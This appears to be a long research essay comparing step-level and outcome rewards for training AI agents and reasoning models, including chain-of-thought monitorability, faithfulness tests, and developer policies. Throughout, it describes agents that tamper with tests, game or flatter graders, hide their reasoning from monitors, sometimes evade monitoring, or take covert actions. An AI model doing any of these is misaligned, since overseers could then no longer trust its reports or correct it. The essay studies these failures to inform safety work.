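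Retraining a grader on known tricks can help. Shihab and Afrin trained theirs on the edits that had fooled it, then attacked it again. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. They warn against reading too much into such progress, because in a simulation with 576 types of attack of known severity, fixing 96% of the types still left one that was 62% as severe as the original worst. Training reinforces whichever weakness raises the score most, so counting the remaining attacks understates the risk they pose.

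Smaller steps limit what an agent can do before the next check, but they require more judgements, and each one may depend on more of what came before. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a grader that scores every line of computer code may penalise valid work because the line ends in an awkward place, while one that scores whole functions gives much less information about where a mistake occurred. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah recommends fairly large steps, each of which might contain about 100 clicks or similar actions.

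Shah would also show the overseer the immediate result of each step. In his example, an agent is booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book". Once the menu appears, the overseer can see the mistake and approve going back, so he expects the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. If the overseer sees the resulting page before scoring the click, the agent is less likely to learn the mistake.

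Letting the overseer see a step's immediate results gives the agent a reason to make the next screen look right. It can do little about that with a single click, but in a step of 100 actions it could write a log, edit a file and open the most flattering page before the overseer looks. Showing immediate results is therefore much safer with small steps than with the large ones that Shah prefers for practical reasons.

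Hindsight feedback, such as Liang and colleagues' simulated consequences, delays the judgement until the rater has seen what the advice leads to. Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan. A rater who likes being praised may approve of the answer at once, but will probably change their mind after seeing the simulated business run out of money. The chatbot then gets more approval by giving an honest warning. This addresses a weakness of foresight approval, where flattery may shape the rater's forecast.

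The drawback is that the consequences now affect the reward. If the simulation shows the rater only the first year's accounts, the chatbot can earn a good rating by recommending that the owner postpone repairs and delay paying suppliers. The accounts look healthy, and the damage comes later. No real business suffers during training, but the chatbot has learned to give this advice and may give it to real owners. A longer and more detailed simulation would expose this trick, but the chatbot would still gain from any harm the simulation left out.

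Developers could instead teach the overseers with hindsight, by having them study how similar steps turned out in earlier projects before rating new ones. This should make the overseers harder to flatter, and the score of a new step still wouldn't depend on its own results. However, the overseers would have to examine what actually happened in those projects, not just the recorded results. If an earlier agent had produced good figures by tampering, overseers who trusted the figures would learn to approve the same steps again.

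## Does rewarding readable reasoning make it the real reasoning?

OpenAI claimed in 2023 that process supervision directly rewards an aligned chain of thought. It added that the reasoning would probably be easier to interpret, because the training encourages a model to follow a process that people have approved. This argument assumes that the model follows the process it writes down.

When a model works on a task, the steps it writes, the computation that produces its answer, and the action it takes may not match one another. Suppose a purchasing agent writes that supplier B has the best delivery record, then orders from supplier B. It may have chosen B because of the delivery record. Or it may tend to pick whichever supplier comes last on a list, and would have found something good to write about any of them. An overseer who sees a sensible reason and a sensible order will approve both in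 either case, so training gives the same reward however the agent made its choice.

Approval depends only on what a model writes or does. Each training update changes the hidden computation, but it favours any computation that leads to approved text and actions, whether or not the text describes that computation. The two purchasing agents behave differently only when the last supplier on the list is a bad choice, and even then the second agent may write a plausible reason for its order.

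### When the text is part of the computation

Rewarding the text comes closest to rewarding the reasoning itself when a model can't do the task without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) traces this need to the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, and results move only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in. Similarly, most people can multiply two single-digit numbers in their heads but need paper for two six-digit ones. A mistake in the written working can then carry through to the answer, so rewarding correct working changes how the model reaches the answer.

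Even then, the text may not contain everything that matters. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model might use words in a way that people can't decode, or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. They think many of the most severe harms probably require difficult reasoning, but not all dangerous actions will. Sending a payment to the wrong account, for example, takes much less planning than breaking into a well-defended network. They therefore distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. On easy tasks, the reasoning is visible only because the model tends to write it out, and further training may remove that tendency.

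### Testing whether written reasoning drives the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produces the answer. They can't easily observe that process, so they usually test faithfulness by changing something and seeing how the model responds.

To test whether models rely on their written reasoning, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into it or reworded it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A model that gives the same answer despite an error in its reasoning probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two more of their tests, which check whether the model gives the same answer with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler in its place. Models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. On most tasks,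 larger and more capable models' reasoning was less faithful, perhaps because they could do more of the work without writing it down.

Another approach is to alter the question given to the model. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested wrong option, could sway a model's answer without any corresponding change in its reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested whether models mentioned the influence of such cues when answering multiple-choice questions. It compared conventional models with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The three reasoning models mentioned the influence much more reliably than conventional models such as GPT-4o, but the tasks were artificial and the test covers only one aspect of faithfulness.

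Other results are less encouraging. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that reasoning models' written reasoning is often unfaithful even when nobody has trained them to hide anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a different warning sign, in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, and give plausible geographical reasons both times. The paper found reasoning models more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

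One of Chua and Evans's experiments, which bears directly on OpenAI's claim, suggests that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. They say this may be why the conventional models did worse. If the effect is general, rewarding reasoning for looking good to a learned overseer could make it a worse guide to what the model is doing.

An overseer doesn't need perfectly faithful reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it is about to cheat is monitorable, even if its explanation of why is muddled. Conversely, *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that models can appear faithful yet remain hard to monitor because they omit key factors. For example, a purchasing agent might list three true reasons for choosing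 a supplier and leave out a fourth that decided the choice.

### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded

Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep models' reasoning monitorable, and their argument conflicts with step-level rewards. When training rewards only final results, it shapes the reasoning only to help the model reach a rewarded answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. If training also rewards the reasoning for being valid, short or inoffensive, the model has to write reasoning that scores well with a grader, and that reasoning may be less informative.

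Ungraded reasoning has already proved useful. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave a monitor access to a coding agent's reasoning, actions and outputs on tasks where the agent had to make a set of tests pass. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. They also found that when training rewards outcomes and penalises bad reasoning, a model can learn to hide the reasoning without giving up the behaviour. A model may hide its reasoning without a penalty too, since the agent in the loan experiment kept nationality out of its summaries even though the reversed monitor rewarded mentioning it.

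A developer therefore has to choose between rewarding a model's reasoning and relying on it to judge whether the model is safe. Because of Goodhart's law, approved reasoning becomes weaker evidence of safety once training has rewarded it.

The two positions come from overlapping groups of researchers. Bowen Baker, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever all contributed to OpenAI's 2023 work on step labels. Baker is also a senior author of the later paper by Korbak and colleagues, which Schulman and Sutskever endorsed. David Lindner and Rohin Shah, who worked on MONA, co-wrote that paper too.

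Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They write that developers might reasonably accept a small loss in monitorability if process supervision dramatically improved alignment.

There is some evidence that shaping a model's reasoning can improve its behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to train the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before they act. The rate of covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they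 recognised that they were being tested. The training taught a general way of reasoning, so the results are little evidence of what would happen if an overseer scored every line. They also depend on researchers being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, which this kind of training might undermine.

It is unclear how far Baker and colleagues' finding applies to MONA. Their agents gained from cheating because training rewarded the outcome. An agent under MONA would have less to hide, since only tricks within a single step would earn reward. There seems to be no published experiment that grades the reasoning of an agent under myopic optimisation, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown.

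### What developers do

OpenAI now advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). This is one of the guidelines that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes for the safety documentation developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Monitors may still read the reasoning, because their job is to catch misbehaviour rather than to assign rewards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring full records of the model's work, including its chains of thought, and calls preserving their monitorability "a core goal of the research program".

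Anthropic has stated a similar policy. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports its safety evaluations, to clarify that it still had not trained on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues as individuals, so it doesn't commit their employers.

Developers have found the policy hard to follow. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, near the end of its training. Redwood estimates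 that setting up a process to catch such faults fairly reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Developers could, for instance, change only the reasoning in random training episodes and check whether the reward changes.

Redwood Research contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed to have avoided the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors and found them in its own past training. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's claim that the errors probably had no substantial effect. OpenAI thought this mainly because access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and because the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

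Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern. The remaining concern was about rare remarks that an average would miss. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes. Suppose the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 episodes in every million, too few to shift an average score, but in a very large training run they might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The model might still have the goal, and its developers would have lost a warning. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence.

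Outsiders are only beginning to check such claims with access to the training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that a team from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

### Approving actions and leaving the reasoning alone

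In Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, overseers judge a proposed action without needing to see the reasoning behind it. This suggests a way to keep both safeguards. The agent reasons in private text, then submits an action with an optional explanation. The overseer scores the submission without reading the private text. A separate monitor reads that text and can stop the action or alert someone, but does not affect the reward. Under MONA, the agent's reasoning would then be reinforced only insofar as it led to an approved action, not for how good the reasoning looked.

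This arrangement could also help with approval hacking. Suppose the purchasing agent tells its overseer that supplier B is reliable, while noting in its private reasoning that the overseer never checks delivery records. The overseer might approve the order, but the monitor could catch the trick. If the overseer also graded the reasoning, the agent would have an incentive to leave that remark out.

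This means the overseer gives up information that would make the action easier to judge. The explanation submitted with the action is a poor substitute, because approval rewards the agent for making it persuasive. Mathematics is difficult for a different reason: the written solution is both the reasoning and the product. A developer could grade the steps of the finished proof and leave the rough work ungraded. That would still reward clear, correct proofs, but it would no longer reward the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI claimed to do in 2023.

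It is also hard to act on what the monitor finds without turning it into a grader. If an agent earns nothing for a blocked action, the monitor has affected the reward. Discarding the episode doesn't entirely solve this, because episodes that use the same trick without suspicious reasoning would stay in the training data and earn approval. Korbak and colleagues warn that even using monitors to find and fix loopholes in the environment could, over many training runs, select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

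Training on outputs can change the private reasoning too, because the same network usually writes both. If an overseer approves only tidy, reassuring explanations, the agent may start to think in the same style. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that something like this has happened at Anthropic. He guesses that its models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't distinguish strongly between thinking and output, and only secondarily because of the accidents. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on any habit of leaving reasoning out. Redwood considers it a mistake to focus too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning, since that may not be enough to keep it monitorable.

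### Ungraded reasoning may still become less informative

In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported results on "controllability", a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. This is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning when asked should also find it hard to disguise that reasoning.

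By September, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If those flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less rather than behaving better.

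Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue. They found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without a chain of thought, as can models with certain architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase controllability. The earlier study had found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced controllability more than tenfold, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. Controllability is also an imperfect proxy, since models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors in OpenAI's tests, according to Inc. Russia.

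Changes in architecture could weaken the argument that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can run text through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing anything. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

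Developers could choose systems with more readable reasoning, but these may cost more to run. Inc. Russia reports that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger one that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. Shared rules could make the extra cost easier to afford. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed common capability thresholds, with monitorability as the main criterion for passing the first. Without readable reasoning, an overseer who approves actions would have to detect deception from the actions and the agent's own explanations.

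## How have step-level rewards fared against outcome rewards in reasoning models?

The first large experiments suggested that step-level feedback made AI systems safer and better at mathematics. But the best-documented reasoning models since 2025 have learned mainly from whether their final answers were right. Most comparisons of the two methods also measure how many final answers are right, so they are a poor test of step-level feedback, which is meant to stop agents from chasing measured results.

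### School problems: similar answers, better reasoning

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written solutions contain at least one wrong step. Human annotators checked the steps. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly answered 12, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

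For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
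| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then training on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitation counts as process-based here because it teaches every step of a human solution. It gave about the same final-answer error as training on answers alone, but its reasoning was faulty much less often. It also needed hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, compared with one to four for training on answers alone.

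The last two rows are almost identical, even though one grader was trained on human step labels and the other only on final answers. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps, possibly because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed with its own training labels, which were based on final answers, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad behaviour such as manipulation can help to produce a good result. The reasoning-error figures are rough. The 3.8% in the last row becomes 0.5% if two annotators must agree on a mistake, and 7.1% if one is enough.

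### Competition problems and the "negative alignment tax"

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels clearly outperformed outcome labels. A model built on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and a reward model picked one. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On newer exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

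These two graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. The graders trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused a wrong answer. Step labels mark the mistake, so the grader does not have to infer it from the outcome. The researchers also found that a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may be why Uesato and colleagues had seen so little difference.

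An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer training method. Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer, and it also led to more solved problems, so they said it had a negative alignment tax. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it, but added that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

The experiment did not establish that training a model on step rewards has a negative tax, because it used the grader only to choose among finished solutions. That leaves the model unchanged, so the grader only has to judge what the model would have written anyway. Suppose that one solution in 100,000 contains a trick that fools the grader. With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the trick will turn up on about 2% of problems. Reinforcement learning would reward the trick each time it appeared, making it more common until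 it might appear in every solution. The padding and empty replies that fooled later step graders emerged under this kind of training. Selection also takes a lot of computation, since the model has to write many solutions to every new question.

### The turn to training on answers

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made reinforcement learning the standard way to build a reasoning model. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. The company did not disclose whether it rewarded individual steps, so o1's success doesn't show whether step-level or outcome rewards work better.

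*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from two simple rewards. One was for a correct answer, which a program checked against an answer key or by running test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The researchers did not constrain the content of the reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of thought would limit what the model could discover.

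The training method compares answers to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each, and the method converted each answer's reward r into an "advantage":

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every part of a right answer more likely, including pointless or mistaken steps. But over many questions, pointless steps should appear about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, so their effects will largely cancel out.

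R1-Zero was trained without step labels, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took a majority vote over several answers. This removed much of the practical case for step labels in mathematics, since a developer could get excellent results from an answer key.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, an alignment tax that DeepSeek accepted because people preferred the result.

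### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek had tried step grading early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, recounts that DeepSeek's report lists process reward models as one of two failed attempts. The other was a search through partial solutions. DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

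- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the work.

The first objection applies more to free-flowing reasoning than to agents, whose commands and tool calls provide natural boundaries between steps. The second is somewhat weaker now that graders have improved. The third is the best supported, because R1-Zero's training run sampled about 5.3 million answers, so even a rare way of fooling a learned grader would probably have come up.

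But the third objection applies equally to learned outcome graders, and DeepSeek used neither learned step graders nor learned outcome graders for reasoning tasks. It did use learned graders for general conversation, where no program can check the answer, but added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek's verdict is that automatic checks are safer than learned judges under heavy training. This doesn't show that judging outcomes is better than judging reasoning steps, and DeepSeek did not test myopic optimisation.

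*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the same distinction, arguing that a process reward model brings back the weakness to gaming that automatic answer checks had removed. It proposes automatic checks for steps as well. Each operation in a program declares what type of result it will return, and a checker confirms that the result is of that type. An operation declared to return a list of dates fails if it returns a paragraph. Persuasive wording is unlikely to help a result pass such a check, but a list of the wrong dates might still pass.

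### The trouble with step labels

DeepSeek's second objection was partly about data. People can label steps reliably but slowly, so many developers estimate the labels from outcomes. Gao and colleagues did this by having a model complete each partial solution.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Team tested this method in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They point out that it measures whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the latest step is right. A strong model may recover from a mistake, while a weak one may fail after a good start.

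One study trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In ProcessBench, a model has to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, so a model can't do well by approving everything. In the other test, the model chose one of eight solutions to each problem and scored a point if the chosen solution's final answer was right.

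| Source of step labels | Labelled examples | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing among eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, existing Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Outcomes, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Graders trained on human labels were by far the best at finding errors, and they used the least data. Yet they were no better at choosing solutions, and none of these graders beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often reach the right answer through faulty working. When only the answer counts, a grader scores better if it accepts such solutions. Many existing graders gave their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests they had become outcome graders. Lightman and colleagues' 78.2% also counts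 right answers regardless of the working, so it measures only indirectly how well their grader checked steps.

As a remedy, the team kept an example only if the outcome estimates and the judge model agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting grader found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

Step labels may also be less necessary than they seem. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that a learner that sees only the total reward for each attempt, rather than a reward for each step, needs extra data that grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. This holds if the data cover the relevant situations well enough. The learner can infer the value of steps by comparing attempts. If steps A and B together earn 1, while A and C earn 0, the difference must come from B and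 C.

A data requirement that grows polynomially with the number of steps can still be large. If it grew with the square of that number, a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as much data as a one-step task. The theorem also assumes that the recorded reward is the goal, so if tampering raises that reward, the step values inferred from it will credit the tampering.

### Combining step and outcome rewards

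Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K. A program compared each step with the calculations in a reference solution, and the step reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for excessive length. They varied the weight of this reward relative to the reward for the final answer. For some of the models, they also assessed whether the reasoning was logically valid on a sample of 45 problems.

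| Weight on step reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% | 53.8% | 40% |
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |

Palandye and colleagues found that the model rewarded only for its steps got the most answers right but had the least valid reasoning. It wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Their abstract claims that this model's reasoning was better, but their own measurements contradict that. Giving the final answer even a 10% weight in the reward seems to have fixed these problems while slightly reducing accuracy, although 45 problems is too small a test to be sure.

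The gain in accuracy may not carry over to larger models or harder tasks. A small model that gets every attempt at a problem wrong learns nothing from an outcome reward, because all the attempts score the same, but step rewards can still differ between attempts. The step rewards here also came from reference solutions, whose last calculation normally gives the answer, so they included much of the outcome reward. Gao and colleagues, who used a learned step grader, gained almost nothing over final-answer rewards, even after stopping their model from padding its solutions.

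### Grading proofs

Answer keys don't help with mathematical proofs, where the reasoning itself must be graded. DeepSeek returned to learned graders for proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. One model reads a whole proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A second model checks that the faults are real, so the first can't justify a low score by inventing some. The model that writes the proofs learns from these scores and also earns reward for assessing its own work accurately. DeepSeek reported gold-medal-level results on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

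DeepSeek had therefore not ruled out learned judges of reasoning altogether. It used one where no program could judge the reasoning, and trained other models to check its judgments. The judge still scores the proof as a whole, though, so this is closer to a careful examiner's grading than to step-level approval.

*LeanPRM* (October 2026) tries to get reliable labels for individual proof steps from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. It uses these labels to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary prose. The labels come from mechanical checks rather than another model's judgments, but the grader is itself a learned model, so a model trained heavily against it could still learn to exploit its errors.

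### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model had learned to check steps by accident. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TIPS, trains a grader to read a solution, reason about it in writing, label each step and predict whether the final answer is right. The grader receives a reward only if that prediction is correct. Checking the steps carefully helps the grader predict correctly, so training should strengthen that checking too.

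TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.3 to 85.2, using 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. The Qwen Team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model scores 78.3, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were only prompted to act as graders, score about 79. OpenAI's older o1-mini scores higher than all of these, at 87.9. The written thinking was essential, since a similar model gained 13.9 points when it could think before giving its labels and only 0.7 when it had to give them immediately.

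Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much the grader's thinking must reveal about the steps. In simplified form:

information about the steps ≥ difficulty − prediction error − looseness

All the terms are in bits. Difficulty is how uncertain the result is before the grader starts thinking, prediction error is the uncertainty from the grader's error rate, and looseness is how uncertain the result would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the difficulty is 0.9 bits and the grader is wrong 5% of the time, which contributes about 0.29 bits. In mathematics, correct steps nearly guarantee a correct answer, so looseness might be 0.1 bits, and the thinking must contain at least 0.51 bits of information about the steps. If looseness is 0.6 bits, that minimum falls to about 0.01 bits.

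Agents' tasks are looser in this sense because an agent can fail without making an obvious mistake, for example by never looking up a crucial fact. TIPS improved the same small model's ability to find an agent's first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Problems also arise in mathematics, where one model became better at predicting results while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut.

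Tampering would cause a more basic problem for TIPS, as it does for any method that derives step labels from outcomes. If passing rigged tests counts as a success, TIPS rewards the grader for predicting that success and may teach it to approve the rigging. TIPS makes checking steps much less work, but only where developers can trust the recorded outcomes.

### What leading laboratories say they use

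The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the same principle. The Qwen Team's 2026 coding work also relies on tests, along with a monitor for agent behavior.

OpenAI and Anthropic have policies against grading private reasoning, which would rule out deliberately rewarding individual steps of thought but still allow rewards for an agent's individual actions. Neither company seems to have published a full account of its rewards. Many researchers consider process reward models an important part of training, but the companies' public statements don't show how often either company uses them for its strongest models.

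### What a harmless step reward preserves

A developer who cares only about results may still want step rewards, because they give an agent feedback long before a task ends. But the developer will want to be sure that these rewards don't change which behaviour is best. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state that step rewards preserve the best behaviour exactly when, at every point in the task, every action that leads to the highest total of step rewards also leads to the best final outcome.

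Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, satisfies this condition. The developer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, which can represent how promising the situation looks. The reward for step t is then

r′(t) = r(t) + β Φ(t+1) − Φ(t)

Here r(t) is the original reward, which is zero until the end of the task, Φ(t) and Φ(t+1) are the potentials before and after the step, and β is the discount factor. The potential after the last step is zero. If β is 1, each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the final outcome minus the starting potential, which the agent can't change. The step rewards give earlier feedback without changing the ranking of complete strategies.

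Wu and colleagues compared step and outcome rewards in a game where an agent has to identify a hidden target and can pay for clues from various tools. Agents trained with outcome rewards or shaped step rewards came close to the best possible plan. Agents rewarded only for the immediate progress from each clue behaved more like short-sighted players. Agents began to plan ahead once the weight on later step rewards reached somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. MONA sets that weight to zero but adds an overseer's foresight, which the short-sighted agents lacked. The tasks were small and the researchers wrote the step rewards by hand, so the exact thresholds mean little for real agents.

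The game didn't allow tampering, and Wu and colleagues don't discuss it, but the same arithmetic applies. Take the agent that can reduce software complaints by fixing a bug, for a recorded outcome of 1, or by making the complaint form tedious, for 2. Suppose the overseer now recognizes the redesign as tampering and sets the potentials accordingly.

| | Fix the bug | Redesign the form |
|---|---|---|
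| Potential before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Potential after the step | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward for the step | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Final reward (recorded outcome minus potential) | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The overseer penalises the redesign immediately, but the final reward offsets the penalty. The redesign's total reward is still 1 higher than the bug fix's, as it would be with no step rewards. Myopic optimisation would train the first step only on its own reward, so it would favour the bug fix.

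A step reward designed to preserve the best-scoring behaviour therefore preserves tampering wherever tampering scores best. To remove the incentive to tamper, the step reward has to change which behaviour is rewarded most, and the agent's recorded score will then fall. On a benchmark that uses the recorded score, this fall looks like an alignment tax. The agent that fixes the bug scores 1 instead of 2, even though it is the only one that has helped the customers. Mathematics benchmarks can't measure this benefit, because a solution can't alter the answer key.

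The problem also occurs in real training. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics chips. An early, smaller model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on, or wrapped it in code that made it look new. Its genuine attempts usually failed, so the copies were probably the only ones to earn any reward. Under the formula DeepSeek used, a success has an advantage of about 3.9 if it is the only one in 16 attempts, compared with 1 if half of them succeed, so training reinforces a lone successful copy especially strongly. Outcome-preserving step rewards would still have left copying as the highest-rewarded strategy.

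The researchers switched to a stronger model, which still found ways to avoid the hard part of the task. They then gave zero reward to any answer that called the standard library's ready-made operations. Repairing the outcome measure itself in this way is a good solution when developers already know what the cheating looks like.

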